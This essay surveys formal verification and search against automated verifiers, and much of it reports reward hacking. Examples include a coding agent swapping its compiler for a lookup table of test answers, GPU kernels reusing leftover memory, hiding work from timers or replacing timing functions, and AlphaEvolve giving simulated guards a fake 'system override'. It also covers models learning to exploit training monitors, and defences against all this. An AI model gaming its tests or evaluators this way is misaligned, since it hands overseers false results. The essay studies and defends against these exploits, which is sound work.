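A formal verifier can cover every input without running the program. In Verus, a verifier for the programming language Rust, a programmer can specify that for any two non-negative inputs in order, a midpoint function must return the value halfway between them, rounded down. The verifier treats the inputs as unknowns and uses a logical constraint solver to check whether any allowed values could break this rule or produce a number that is too large. Such values exist for `(low + high) / 2`, but the solver can prove that there are none for `low + (high - low) / 2`, which would have taken 585 years to establish by testing.

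Loops make this harder, because a loop can repeat any number of times. Somebody has to supply an *invariant*, a statement that remains true after every repetition, and finding a good one can take insight. DafnyBench measures this skill with 782 programs in the language Dafny. The test removes the invariants and other hints, and a model has to restore enough of them for the verifier to accept the program. The best result in the original study was about 68 percent, according to *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026). By September 2025, *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) reported that the best single model succeeded on 89.2 percent of the programs and that at least one model succeeded on 96.8 percent.

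Writing both the program and the proof is harder. Given 157 tasks with formal specifications, GPT-5 solved 76.4 percent in Dafny but only 30.7 percent in Verus. It solved 38 percent of a separate collection of 4,006 tasks in Lean.

These were self-contained exercises, but Ma and colleagues extended formal verification to all 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified. In one problem, a plotting program cut off part of a histogram because it calculated the edges of the plot incorrectly. The formal specification requires every point of the shape to lie inside a box and each side of the box to touch at least one point. Without the second requirement, a box that is far too large would pass.

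Verifying an entire project would take far too much work, so Ma and colleagues verified only the new code and wrote down assumptions about the existing functions it calls. The verifiers also don't support all of Python, so the model first wrote each solution in a form that a verifier accepts, then wrote a matching patch for the real project. The proof covers only the first version. Random tests and language models checked the assumptions and whether the patch matches that version, so this part of the guarantee is not exact.

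| What Claude Opus 4.8 received | Patches that passed the hidden tests | Patches that passed and had a verified counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Bug report only | 85.0% | not applicable |
| Bug report and a verifier, writing its own specification | 83.8–85.6% | 84.0–85.4% |
| Bug report and the location of the fix | 88.2% | not applicable |
| Bug report, a verifier and a correct specification | 94.0–96.2% | 93.6–95.0% |

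The ranges cover three verification tools. With a correct specification, the model nearly always found a program and a proof. Some of the ten-point gain, but less than a third, came from learning which functions to change, based on a comparison with the model that was given only their location.

A verifier did not help when the model had to write the specification itself. In a separate experiment, only 56 percent of the model's specifications passed an audit by other language models. The most common fault was a specification gap, meaning that the specification constrained only some of the functions involved in the bug.

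Writing the correct specifications took work and information that the table doesn't show. The system that wrote them could see the human fix and the hidden tests, and it revised each specification until any program that satisfied it should pass those tests. Someone fixing a new bug has neither the fix nor the tests. The experiment therefore measures how much a specification helps once somebody has worked out exactly what the program should do.

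Some requirements don't fit into a specification of this kind. When Ma and colleagues applied their method to 266 Python problems from SWE-bench Pro, they could not express 22 of them with any of the tools. Most of those 22 involved only renaming or moving code, which doesn't change what a program returns but can matter to the people who maintain it.

### Did more code become more software?

Tests that take little compute to run let a model produce a lot of code that works well enough to submit. Two large studies looked at what happened to that code after it was submitted.

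*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business-software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double accepted pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached this goal in the tenth month. The average active developer submitted 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026.

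The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the doubling didn't come from splitting work into smaller pieces. But not all of it was due to AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate is an increase of 46 percent. This figure is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt the tools and how much to use them.

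Human review did not keep pace with the number of pull requests per reviewer, which doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share reviewed with a written comment fell from 39 to 21 percent, while AI review grew from about 19 to 84 percent. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But that share would not reflect bugs that nobody has noticed yet, or code that is slowly becoming harder to maintain.

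The second study, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026), measured how much of the additional code reached a release. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers share and manage code, and compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar developer in the same week one year earlier. Across all types of tool, developers who adopted one recorded 180 percent more changes to their code and worked on 50 percent more projects, but published only 30 percent more releases.

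This comparison somewhat exaggerates the contrast. Eastwood's *AI boosts worker productivity* explains that the researchers calculated no effect on releases for fully autonomous agents, because those agents can't publish releases themselves. The 30 percent therefore comes from autocomplete and from agents that work alongside the developer, which together raised the number of recorded changes by 140 percent. The contrast is still large for a single type of tool. Agents that work alongside the developer increased lines of code by 741 percent, pull requests by 65 percent and releases by 20 percent.

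Demirer and colleagues attribute the drop to the work that people still do between writing code and releasing it, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to publish. In their model, human effort and AI-written code are poor substitutes, so even unlimited code would increase releases only up to a limit.

They also looked at four marketplaces for applications, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new applications has grown since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new applications in their first three months has not risen in any. A growing share of new applications never attracts even a modest number of users. The additional applications may be poor, or people may not have discovered them yet, and the data don't show which. The study also leaves out software that companies write for their own use, which could account for much of the benefit.

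## What happens when the search finds a flaw in the verifier?

Most of the wrong patches in SWE-bench passed because the tests happened to miss the mistake. A search that keeps the highest-scoring candidates can go wrong more systematically, since it also keeps those that score well because of a flaw in the verifier. Researchers call this *reward hacking*.

Georgiev and colleagues ran into it on the first problem they gave AlphaEvolve. The task was to find a function $f$ that overlaps strongly with every copy of itself shifted by up to 1, which means making

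$$\min_{0\le t\le 1}\int f(x)\,f(x+t)\,dx\;\Big/\left(\int |f(x)|\,dx\right)^{2}$$

as large as possible. Mathematicians have proved that this ratio cannot exceed 0.411. The evaluator estimated the integrals from the function's values at finitely many points, and AlphaEvolve could propose any function at all. Sooner or later it always produced a highly irregular function for which the estimate was badly wrong, and the score was impossibly high.

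### Why search is drawn to flaws

Suppose one candidate in 100,000 exploits a flaw in the verifier and scores higher than any candidate could without it. A search through 1,000 candidates has about a 1 percent chance of finding such an exploit. A search through a million will find about ten, and one is enough, because the highest score wins regardless of how many other candidates there are. An evolutionary system then gives the winner to the language model as an example to build on, and reinforcement learning makes similar candidates more likely, so the exploit becomes more common.

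*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise programs, on 30 large tasks. Each task had a visible set of tests and a hidden one. One task was to write a compiler for the language C. During one search, the agent wrote a genuine 7,900-line compiler that passed 53 percent of the visible tests and 43 percent of the hidden ones. Later it ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line table. Its new "compiler" only looked up each program in the table. This version passed 97 percent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones, and the search selected it over the genuine compiler.

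Longer searches are more likely to find such exploits. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, an agent improved its score on public tasks without improving on hidden ones 26.4 percent of the time after 10 steps and 57.8 percent after 100. If every step carried the same independent risk, the rate would have reached 95 percent after 100 steps. The slower rise suggests that some tasks have flaws that are easy to reach and others have few or none.

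### Repairing mathematical evaluators

For the overlap problem, Georgiev and colleagues would now allow only step functions with a fixed step width. A program can integrate these without sampling, so irregular behaviour between the sample points can no longer distort the result. However, the search can then only approximate smoother functions.

Another flaw came from the evaluator approximating a curve with straight lines. The problem was to find the smallest possible share of triangles in a network for every possible share of links. AlphaEvolve returned 100 networks, each of which gave one point on a graph, and the evaluator joined the points with straight lines and measured the area underneath. The true curve bulges upwards in places, so a straight line between two valid points can pass below it, through combinations that no network has. AlphaEvolve placed its points so that the lines cut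 off as much area as possible.

The researchers noticed the flaw because the area was smaller than the proven minimum. On an open problem, the same score could have looked like a new record. They fixed the evaluator using a proven limit on how fast the share of triangles can grow as links are added. The new evaluator drew a horizontal line to the left of each point and a line of slope 3 to the right, and the true curve cannot rise above either. AlphaEvolve then converged to the correct curve.

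Rounding is another source of flaws. Computers usually store numbers to about 16 significant digits, and a search can find candidates for which the small rounding errors matter. For the uncertainty inequality, Georgiev and colleagues tried both a fast evaluator with ordinary arithmetic and a slower, more reliable one that used exact fractions. Fractions avoid rounding, but their numerators and denominators can grow at every step.

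*Interval arithmetic* is a compromise that stores a lower and an upper bound for each number and always rounds outwards. With three decimal places, one third becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334, and tripling it gives 0.999 to 1.002. This proves that the result is greater than 0.99, but not that it is at least 1. An evaluator that accepts a candidate only when these bounds prove the claim will not accept a false claim because of rounding errors, but it may reject some good candidates, especially after long calculations that widen the intervals.

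A guaranteed result can also be slightly weaker than an estimated one. In one problem, AlphaEvolve looked for the largest solid object that can get through a corridor with two turns in different planes. Standard geometry software accumulated errors over thousands of operations, so the team represented the object as many small cells, moved it in tiny steps and counted only the cells that provably stayed inside the corridor throughout. This guaranteed a volume of at least 1.81, while their best estimate was 1.84. Both are above 1.77, the estimated volume of the better of two earlier designs.

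A strict check is often slow, so one can search with a fast check and apply the strict one afterwards. But the search may then use its whole budget on candidates that the strict check rejects. Bérczi faced this problem when using AlphaEvolve to reconstruct a network from copies that each lacked one point. The first evaluator compared networks by a quick fingerprint, which different networks can share, so a program might have learned to match fingerprints instead of networks. Bérczi switched to exact comparison, at least for the smaller networks. He also ran about ten short experiments per problem instead of one long one, which let him close loopholes between runs.

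Even an evaluator without loopholes can guide a search badly. Georgiev and colleagues conclude that the choice of verifier strongly affects what AlphaEvolve finds, and that some evaluators lead it towards trivial solutions. They also found that a gradual score sometimes works better than a count. In a search for seven infinite cylinders that all touch one another, scoring the distances between them worked better than counting the pairs that touched. AlphaEvolve reduced the total error to about $10^{-23}$, but this doesn't prove that the cylinders touch, so the final step still needs an exact method.

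### Code that only seemed fast

A search has more to exploit when it produces programs than when it produces mathematical objects, because a program runs on the same computer as the check. A well-documented example is code for GPUs, the chips that run most AI systems. Programmers call a small GPU routine a kernel, a term unrelated to Lean's kernel. KernelBench is a collection of tasks in which a model receives working code and must write a kernel that produces the same output faster.

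In February 2025 the company Sakana AI said its new system made CUDA code 10 to 100 times faster. Outside analysts could not confirm the gains. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that the company later admitted its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluator, which sometimes let it bypass the correctness check.

*Kevin* (2025) describes a memory flaw in KernelBench's evaluator, which ran the original code and then immediately ran the new routine. The new routine could receive the same block of memory for its output, with the correct answer still in it. A routine that computed only part of the output therefore passed the check, and Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* reports that some routines did no work at all.

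Other tricks distort the measured running time. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a later collection of GPU tasks, reports that some agents hid work in an extra stream, a separate queue of GPU operations that the timer did not cover. Others computed the answer once and returned a stored copy in every timed run, and some replaced the timing function.

To counter these tricks, the collection's evaluator runs each submission in a separate process, varies the inputs, shifts the memory addresses between runs and checks that nobody has replaced the timing functions. A language model also reads the code for suspicious patterns, and a person reviews any routine before it becomes a new baseline. Before releasing the tasks, the developers ran an AI agent on every one and dropped those in which it found an exploitable ambiguity.

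Some of these defences hinder honest programmers. The evaluator bans running several streams of work at once because agents used extra streams to hide work, but extra streams can also make legitimate programs faster. Its standard way of allocating memory can put some routines at a disadvantage. Human review takes time, which is presumably why it is reserved for the most important submissions.

One safeguard that takes almost no effort is to compare a program's measured running time with the shortest time the hardware allows. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 137 billion operations, and Nvidia's H100 chip can do at most about 990 trillion per second. The multiplication must therefore take at least 0.138 milliseconds, and any shorter measurement is wrong. This check catches impossible times but misses false speed-ups that stay within the limit.

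Independent re-checking catches more hacks. *KernelBench-Verified* (2026) added hidden tests and a stricter speed standard, after which 453 routines still seemed faster than the original code. An audit with two language models as judges then confirmed six more hacks among them, or 1.3 percent. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) installs each routine in the software that would use it. A separate process measures how long a user waits for a response, so hiding work from a timer inside the routine gains nothing. This check requires running a whole AI system to judge one small routine.

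### Programs that satisfy only the tests

The lookup-table compiler was an extreme case. Nearly every agent in SpecBench did almost perfectly on the visible tests, and Zhao and colleagues use the term "reward hacking" broadly, for the whole difference between the visible and hidden pass rates. In one database program, each type of query worked alone but not in combination with others, so the program passed all the visible tests but only 35 percent of the hidden ones. Failures like this were common, while deliberate exploits were rare. An agent that builds a database badly has a different fault from one that memorises the answers, although both can pass the visible tests.

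The largest differences grew with the size of the task, from 21 percentage points for programs under 10,000 lines to 100 for those over 25,000. Stronger models had smaller differences, but none reached zero. More search did not reliably reduce the differences.

Published rates of reward hacking vary widely, largely because researchers count different things. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* counts any gain in the public score without a real gain, which includes honest work that failed to carry over. By that measure, the rate was 73.8 percent on KernelBench and 46.8 percent on a collection of algorithm-design tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) counts exploits by agents that use tools. Simple changes to the environment reduced their rate by 5.7 percentage points, a relative drop of 87.7 percent, which implies a fall from about 6.5 to 0.8 percent. The agents still completed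 as many tasks as before.

*EvilGenie* (2025) found reward hacking in all three commercial coding agents it tested, even on problems with clear instructions. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the more capable ones did this less often, but they may still cheat on harder tasks. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* supports this possibility, since some models that never cheated on its standard tasks did so on harder versions. Models can also cheat on tasks that are possible to complete. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* describes models that attacked the evaluation software when asked to speed up realistic programs.

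The most common repair is to add hidden tests, which somebody has to write. These tests stay useful only while their results don't guide the search, because otherwise the search can adapt to them as it did to the visible tests. They can therefore be used to detect bad programs, but not to help the generator write better ones.

Zhao and colleagues also tried making the visible tests more like the hidden ones. For the database, this reduced the difference between the visible and hidden pass rates from 35 to 9 percentage points. For the C compiler, the difference grew by 25 points, apparently because the agent had difficulty passing so many tests at once. Better tests helped when the agent was able to do the task properly but the original tests didn't require it to.

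Asking an agent to criticise its own work takes fewer resources but is less reliable. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, self-criticism lowered the rate of reward hacking on KernelBench by 17 to 19 points in some cases, but it made no consistent difference on the algorithm tasks and sometimes made matters worse.

### Does a loop turn a predictor into an optimiser?

Codey, the frozen language model in FunSearch, only predicted text, and its prompt did not include the evaluator. Yet the whole system optimised for higher scores and got much better results than Codey did without evolution.

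The language model and evaluator together can be described as a goal-directed optimiser whose goal is the evaluator's score. No component needs to have that goal, because keeping the higher-scoring programs and building on them is enough to move the system towards higher scores. If this description is right, the system should follow the score even where it departs from what people wanted, and the gap should grow as the search gets longer. Changing the evaluator should also redirect the system, even if the language model stays the same.

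A sceptic can reply that a bounded search over one kind of object is not an agent. FunSearch proposes priority functions, scores them and stops. It makes no plans that outlast the run and cannot affect anything outside its list of programs. On this view, failures should be confined to the kind of object being searched, and narrowing that kind should remove whole classes of failure. The search should not resist when people correct the evaluator.

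The triangle problem fits both descriptions. AlphaEvolve optimised the faulty area score past the point where it was meaningful, then optimised the corrected score just as readily. FunSearch's cap sets support the sceptic's view, because the fixed skeleton ruled out false records however long the search ran. The two views are compatible here because a system can push towards a higher score while being limited in how far it can get.

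What the search can exploit depends on what people let it propose. A cap set is a list of strings and cannot alter the program that checks it. A GPU routine can replace the clock that times it, and a coding agent with access to other software can run somebody else's compiler. Whether such a search is really bounded therefore depends on how well people isolate it.

A more capable generator can also target the verifier itself. In one of Georgiev and colleagues' experiments, AlphaEvolve wrote programs that questioned three guards in a logic puzzle to find a prize of 110 dollars. Cheap language models played the guards. AlphaEvolve soon found a logically perfect strategy, but it earned only 83 dollars on average because the guards misunderstood the complicated questions. Clearer wording raised the average to 94 dollars. The model's notes then included a proposal to "attack the framework of the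 simulation itself", and a later program won the full 110 dollars every time by telling the guards that a system override required them to answer truthfully.

FunSearch could find flaws only by chance, because Codey had no information about how its programs were scored. In the puzzle, the model identified the weak point and described the exploit before the evaluator had scored it, so some of the optimisation happened inside the predictor. This weakens the sceptic's case when the loop is built around a capable model, although the model had been told to earn as much as possible and nothing it did had effects outside the game.

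AlphaProof differs from both systems because its loop updates the network, which retains much of what earlier searches found. Lean checked every proof, so the network learned to prove theorems. A flawed verifier would have rewarded exploits as well as valid proofs, and the network would have learned both.

There is some evidence of this in coding models. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* reports exploitation rates of 0.6 percent for models trained without reinforcement learning and 13.9 percent for models trained with it, according to Zhao and colleagues. The models may differ in other ways, so the training may not explain the whole gap. If it explains much of it, these models learn to exploit the verifiers they train on and then do the same to new ones, whereas a frozen model would start each search unaffected by the last exploit.

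Correcting the habit during training is also difficult. *Steering RL Training* uses a monitor to flag suspected reward hacking, and compares screening out the flagged attempts with penalising them. Penalties reduced hacking more, but they also harmed the model's coding ability more when the monitor was inaccurate. In some runs the model learned to exploit flaws in the monitor.

It is safest for a verifier's designer to treat the whole loop as an optimiser that will find whatever the check gets wrong. That doesn't make FunSearch or AlphaProof an agent with aims of its own. None of the systems described here tried to stop people from correcting its evaluator or kept pursuing a score after its run had ended. But few of the experiments gave a system the opportunity to do either, so the absence of such behaviour is weak evidence about coding agents that have broad access to a computer and have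 trained on imperfect tests.

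## Why do some problems stay hard although answers are easy to check?

An exact check can reject a wrong guess without giving any hint of how to find the right one. SHA-256, a *hash function* that protects much of the internet's traffic, turns any input into a string of 256 bits. For the input "hello", the output begins 2cf24dba in hexadecimal. Someone who knows only the output can test a guess at the input exactly, in about a microsecond. But the guess "Hello", which is wrong by one capital letter, produces an output that begins 185f8db3, and nothing about that output shows that the guess was close. According to *Computational Records with Aging Hardware* (2021), the output of a good hash function should look like random bits with no detectable relation to the input.

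A search could still score its guesses by how many output bits match the target. A random guess matches 128 of the 256 on average, and about one guess in 300 matches 150 or more. But as far as anyone knows, small changes to a guess that matched 150 bits do no better than fresh guesses, so building on the best candidates, as FunSearch does, doesn't help. That leaves blind guessing, which takes around $2^{256}$ (about $10^{77}$) tries, or about $10^{59}$ seconds at a billion billion tries per second. Levin's universal search doesn't help either, because it is only about as good as the best program, and the best known program is too slow to be useful.

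These figures assume that the input was random. If it was one of the million most common passwords, a program can hash the whole list and find the input in about a second. The verifier is the same in both cases, but in the second the generator has a useful prior.

A *one-way function* is quick to compute but infeasible to reverse. Nobody has proved that one exists, and a proof would also show that P and NP differ. Trust in the hash function SHA-256 rests on a long record of failed attacks. Alamgir, Nejati and Bright (2024), in *SHA-256 Collision Attack with Programmatic SAT*, cite more than twenty years of intense scrutiny. At that time, the best attacks could find two inputs with the same output only in versions of the function with fewer steps.

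A problem's record of resisting attack can end suddenly. On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly announced that their researchers had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies didn't name the algorithms, but they said the new US standards for resisting quantum computers are unaffected. One of those standards, SLH-DSA, builds its signatures entirely from hash functions and allows the use of SHA-256, so reversing SHA-256 is probably still infeasible.

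### What a search needs besides a check

In 2023 Romera-Paredes and colleagues wrote that FunSearch works best on problems with an efficient evaluator, a "rich" score that measures improvement instead of only pass or fail, and a skeleton that isolates the part to evolve.

"Mathematical discoveries from program search with large language models", the paper that introduced FunSearch, gives MAX-SAT as an example of a problem where partial success can be scored. The aim in MAX-SAT is to set true-or-false variables so that as many clauses as possible, such as "x or y or not z", are true. An assignment that satisfies 95 of 100 clauses is better than one that satisfies 90, so a search can rank assignments that fall short. The paper placed theorem proving outside FunSearch's scope because it was unclear how to score an unfinished proof. AlphaProof later did this with a network that estimates how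 many steps a proof still needs, trained using millions of easier statements.

A detailed score is not enough to make a problem easy. One can write the problem of finding an input with a given SHA-256 hash as a list of at least tens of thousands of clauses, and score a guess by how many are true. Some clauses describe each step of the computation, and 256 more fix the output. If we start from a wrong input and compute all the intermediate values correctly, every clause about the computation is true, and only about 128 of the output clauses are false. A blind guess therefore satisfies more than 99 percent of the clauses. The score is exact and finely graded, but it is useless for deciding which guess to build on. For cap sets, by contrast, programs that produced large sets were good starting points for programs that produced larger ones.

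Easier versions of a problem help only if the methods that work on them also work on the full problem. Cryptographers practise on easier versions of SHA-256, which they can make by leaving out any number of its 64 steps. But its designers included enough steps that the known methods fail well before reaching all 64.

### A simple game that self-play learns badly

Nim has exact rules and a winning method that a child can learn, yet AlphaZero-style training does badly at it. Two players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several heaps, and whoever takes the last counter wins.

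The winning method is to write the size of each heap in binary and leave an even number of 1s in every column. Take heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9:

| Heap | 8s | 4s | 2s | 1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Number of 1s | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 |

The first and last columns have an odd number of 1s. Taking the whole heap of 9 makes every column even. The opponent's next move changes exactly one heap, which makes at least one column odd, and the first player can always make every column even again. The empty board has only even columns, so the first player takes the last counter.

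Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, trained an AlphaZero-style program on this game and measured how often its value network correctly identified the winning side.

| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | over 60% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% |

With seven heaps, the value network was no better than a coin toss and the policy was barely better than choosing moves at random, even though the game has so few positions that a computer could list them all in a moment.

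Search sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. In one six-heap position, the policy gave four losing moves higher probabilities than the winning move, but the search favoured the winning move after 65,536 simulations. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the search did not correct the mistake in more than four million simulations. The only winning move is to take seven from the heap of 9, but the policy gave a 97.4 percent probability to taking eight, and the search tried the winning move only about nine times. A correct value estimate for the position after the winning move would have made the search return to it after the first try, so the value network's estimate was presumably wrong too.

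Nim is hard because it depends on *parity*, whether a count is odd or even. If one heap is hidden, the others give almost no information about who is winning, whereas seeing most of a Go board usually gives a fair idea of who is ahead. Similar Nim positions can have opposite values, so a network that judges a position by its resemblance to earlier ones makes mistakes.

Two control experiments support this explanation. Zhou and Riis replaced the network with a table with a separate entry for each position. On five heaps, the table reached about 80 percent accuracy, and its choice of moves was about twice as accurate as the network's. They also changed the rules so that each player could take only from certain heaps. This removes parity from the game, because the best plan is to take one counter at a time. The same program learned this version within ten rounds of training.

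The evidence is weaker for larger boards. Zhou and Riis tried the table only on five heaps, where its value estimates were about as accurate as the network's. They also trained a small network with at most 100 simulations per move, and acknowledge that they did not test every reasonable design.

A different input can remove much of the difficulty. Riis (2024), in *Overcoming a Learning Bottleneck in Impartial Games*, gave a network the previous position as well as the current one. Suppose a player has left heaps of 1, 3, 5 and 7, with every binary column even, and the opponent reduces the 7 to 2. In binary, 7 is 111 and 2 is 010, so the opponent has upset the 4s and 1s columns. The player can restore both by removing the heap of 5, which is 101. The network only has to compare the changed heap before and after the move, instead of counting over the whole board. With a million worked examples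 on 20 heaps, a network given both positions learned these replies, while one given only the current position did poorly. But the examples came with the right answers, and Riis doesn't claim that self-play would find the method.

### Open problems with checkable answers

Unsolved mathematical problems whose answers a computer can check are a good test of how far a cheap verifier gets a strong generator. Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, present HorizonMath, a collection of 113 problems. Ten have known solutions and serve for calibration. The problems fall into three classes:

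| The problem asks for | Example | The check |
|---|---|---|
| an exact formula for a number known only as a decimal | an integral from physics, about 1.77425 | compare up to 20 digits |
| an object that beats the published record | seven rulers with six marks each, none longer than 111 units, on which no distance between marks occurs twice | measure the object |
| an object that nobody has found | three 10×10 grids with each digit once per row and column, where overlaying any two produces all 100 pairs of digits | test every required property |

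The check on formulas is not exact, because a wrong formula could agree to 20 digits, especially if the model adjusted it to fit. The instructions therefore reveal at most five significant figures, and a language model screens the answers for forbidden shortcuts such as numerical integration. The screening mattered because one version of GPT-5.6 Sol submitted 50 answers that matched numerically but broke the rules.

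Each model normally had one attempt per problem. GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting did best, solving 13 of the 113 problems (11.5 percent): seven of the ten calibration problems and six of the 103 previously unsolved ones. GPT-5.4 Pro also solved three of those six, and most other models solved only calibration problems. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra may well do better.

Four of the new solutions are formulas, and two improve published bounds. For the integral in the table, the answer was

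$$\frac{\Gamma(1/4)^2}{8\sqrt{\pi}}+\frac{\Gamma(3/4)^2}{\sqrt{\pi}},$$

where $\Gamma$ extends the factorial to fractions. It agrees with the integral to 140 digits, and Wang and colleagues also print a derivation. Experts in the relevant fields confirmed all six solutions.

No model found any of the missing objects in the third class. Partial credit from the verifier would not have helped, because the models had only one attempt per problem and could not have used a score to guide another. These problems may simply be harder, and some may have no solution. For instance, nobody knows whether the three 10×10 grids exist.

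### Does training on verified answers add abilities?

If a model never produces a right answer, reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. Researchers disagree about whether this limits training to what the *base model* (the model before reinforcement learning) could already do with enough attempts. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026) describes both positions.

On one view, training only *sharpens* the model, which means it makes the model give right answers more often on problems it could already sometimes solve. Yue and colleagues made the best-known case for this in 2025 by comparing models before and after training. The trained models solved more problems when each model had one attempt, but the base models solved more when each had many attempts.

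Training can raise a model's average success rate while reducing the number of problems it can solve. Suppose a base model solves problem A in 30 percent of attempts and problem B in 1 percent, and training raises A to 90 percent but lowers B to zero. The average success rate with one attempt rises from 15.5 to 45 percent. But with 500 attempts at each problem, the base model will almost certainly solve both, while the trained model will solve only A.

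*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) reports that base models can already check their work and backtrack from mistakes, and that by one account training mainly teaches them when to do so. For Qwen3, starting the answer with a short cue such as "Alright" recovers much of the gain from training. Since such a cue can't teach the model mathematics, that part of the gain must come from abilities it already had.

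Researchers who disagree use artificial tasks, such as the number puzzle Countdown, where they can control what the model has to learn. They found that training on these tasks substantially raised pass@k, the chance of success within $k$ attempts. We would not expect much improvement at large $k$ if training only made existing answers more frequent.

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives* argues that training on manageable steps lets a model complete long reasoning chains it could not complete before. Suppose a problem takes five independent steps, and the base model gets each right 10 percent of the time. It solves the whole problem about once in 100,000 attempts. If training on easier problems raises its accuracy on each step to 90 percent, it solves the whole problem about 59 percent of the time.

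Whether this is a new ability depends partly on how one defines "new". The base model could in principle have found the answer, but 1,000 attempts would have had only a 1 percent chance of producing it. For practical purposes, training that makes a solution 59,000 times as likely has extended what the system can do. AlphaProof's results give this view some support, since its final network solved problems that earlier versions missed even with far more search. Neither view explains how training could start when every step has a negligible chance of success.

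### How certain is it that these problems are hard?

Finding an answer can also turn out to be much easier than experts believed. HAWK is a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that Claude Mythos Preview had found a much better attack on it. Earlier researchers had shown that an extra symmetry in the scheme's underlying mathematical structure would make an attack easier, and the model found such a symmetry.

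For HAWK-256, a small version meant as a target for attackers, the symmetry reduced the estimated work from $2^{64}$ to $2^{38}$ steps, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News' *Claude AI Just Cracked a Post-Quantum Test Scheme* (2026) reports that the model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing to develop the attack, with occasional guidance from a non-specialist. The larger versions remain impractical to break.

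Checking whether a key works was as easy before the attack was discovered as afterward. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026) explains that anyone can run the attack and see whether the recovered key signs messages. The post also notes that a second result, a faster attack on a weakened version of the AES cipher, is harder to verify. That attack is still far too slow to run, so people have to check an argument about its speed.

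Complexity theorists had a similar surprise in October 2026. *3-SAT* is the problem of deciding whether some assignment of true or false to $n$ variables makes every clause in a list true, where each clause has at most three variables. Checking an assignment takes one pass through the list, but there are $2^n$ possible assignments. The Exponential Time Hypothesis stated that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least $2^{cn}$ steps on the hardest cases, for some fixed $c$ greater than zero. OpenAI's AI refuted it with a proof checked in Lean, as Lance Fortnow describes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Many results about the hardness of other problems assumed the hypothesis and no longer have that support.

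The refutation means that an algorithm can solve 3-SAT with $n$ variables in $2^{g(n)}$ steps, where $g(n)/n$ shrinks towards zero as $n$ grows. If $g(n)$ were $\sqrt{n}$ (an illustration, not the actual bound), 10,000 variables would take $2^{100}$ steps instead of $2^{10{,}000}$. Such an algorithm can still be far too slow to use. It poses no evident threat to SHA-256, because inverting SHA-256 takes tens of thousands of variables when written as 3-SAT, and $2^{g(n)}$ could easily exceed the $2^{256}$ steps of blind guessing.

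Whether P equals NP also remains open. They would be equal only if the running time $2^{g(n)}$ were polynomial, which requires $g(n)$ to grow no faster than a multiple of $\log n$, since $2^{k\log_2 n}=n^k$. An algorithm that fast, with a small enough $k$, could also reverse SHA-256. Nobody has found one or proved that none exists.

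## How far can systems get without an exact verifier?

The strongest evidence that a system can do very well without an exact verifier comes from the International Mathematical Olympiad. In July 2025 two AI systems reached gold-medal standard there with proofs in ordinary language, which no program can check exactly. A year earlier, AlphaProof had helped reach silver-medal standard, but it needed Lean, experts to translate the problems, and days of computing.

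### Olympiad proofs in ordinary language

One of the systems was a version of Google's Gemini with Deep Think, a mode that explores several possible solutions at once. *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* (Luong and Lockhart, 2025) reports that the system solved five of the six problems within the contest's time limit and scored 35 of 42 points. The Olympiad's coordinators graded its proofs by the same criteria as the students' solutions. Google had trained the model with reinforcement learning on theorem-proving data, among other things, and gave it a collection of good solutions to other problems.

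An experimental OpenAI model got the same score without tools. Three former medallists graded each proof and had to agree on the mark, according to the announcement reproduced in *OpenAI claims IMO gold medal* (2025), a forum discussion. OpenAI wrote that the result had required going beyond "clear-cut, verifiable rewards". The problems were unusually easy that year, and one participant in the discussion cited a difficulty chart that showed 2025 as the first contest in 20 years with five fairly easy problems. But scores kept rising, and models from Huawei and Xiaohongshu got full marks at the 2026 Olympiad, according to The Standard's *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*.

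A fallible check can also help a model do better than it does unaided. When researchers gave the 2025 IMO problems to leading public models, none earned even a bronze medal. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) put existing models in a loop that checked and revised their proofs, and reached gold. The loop presumably also used more computing, so the checking may not account for all of the improvement.

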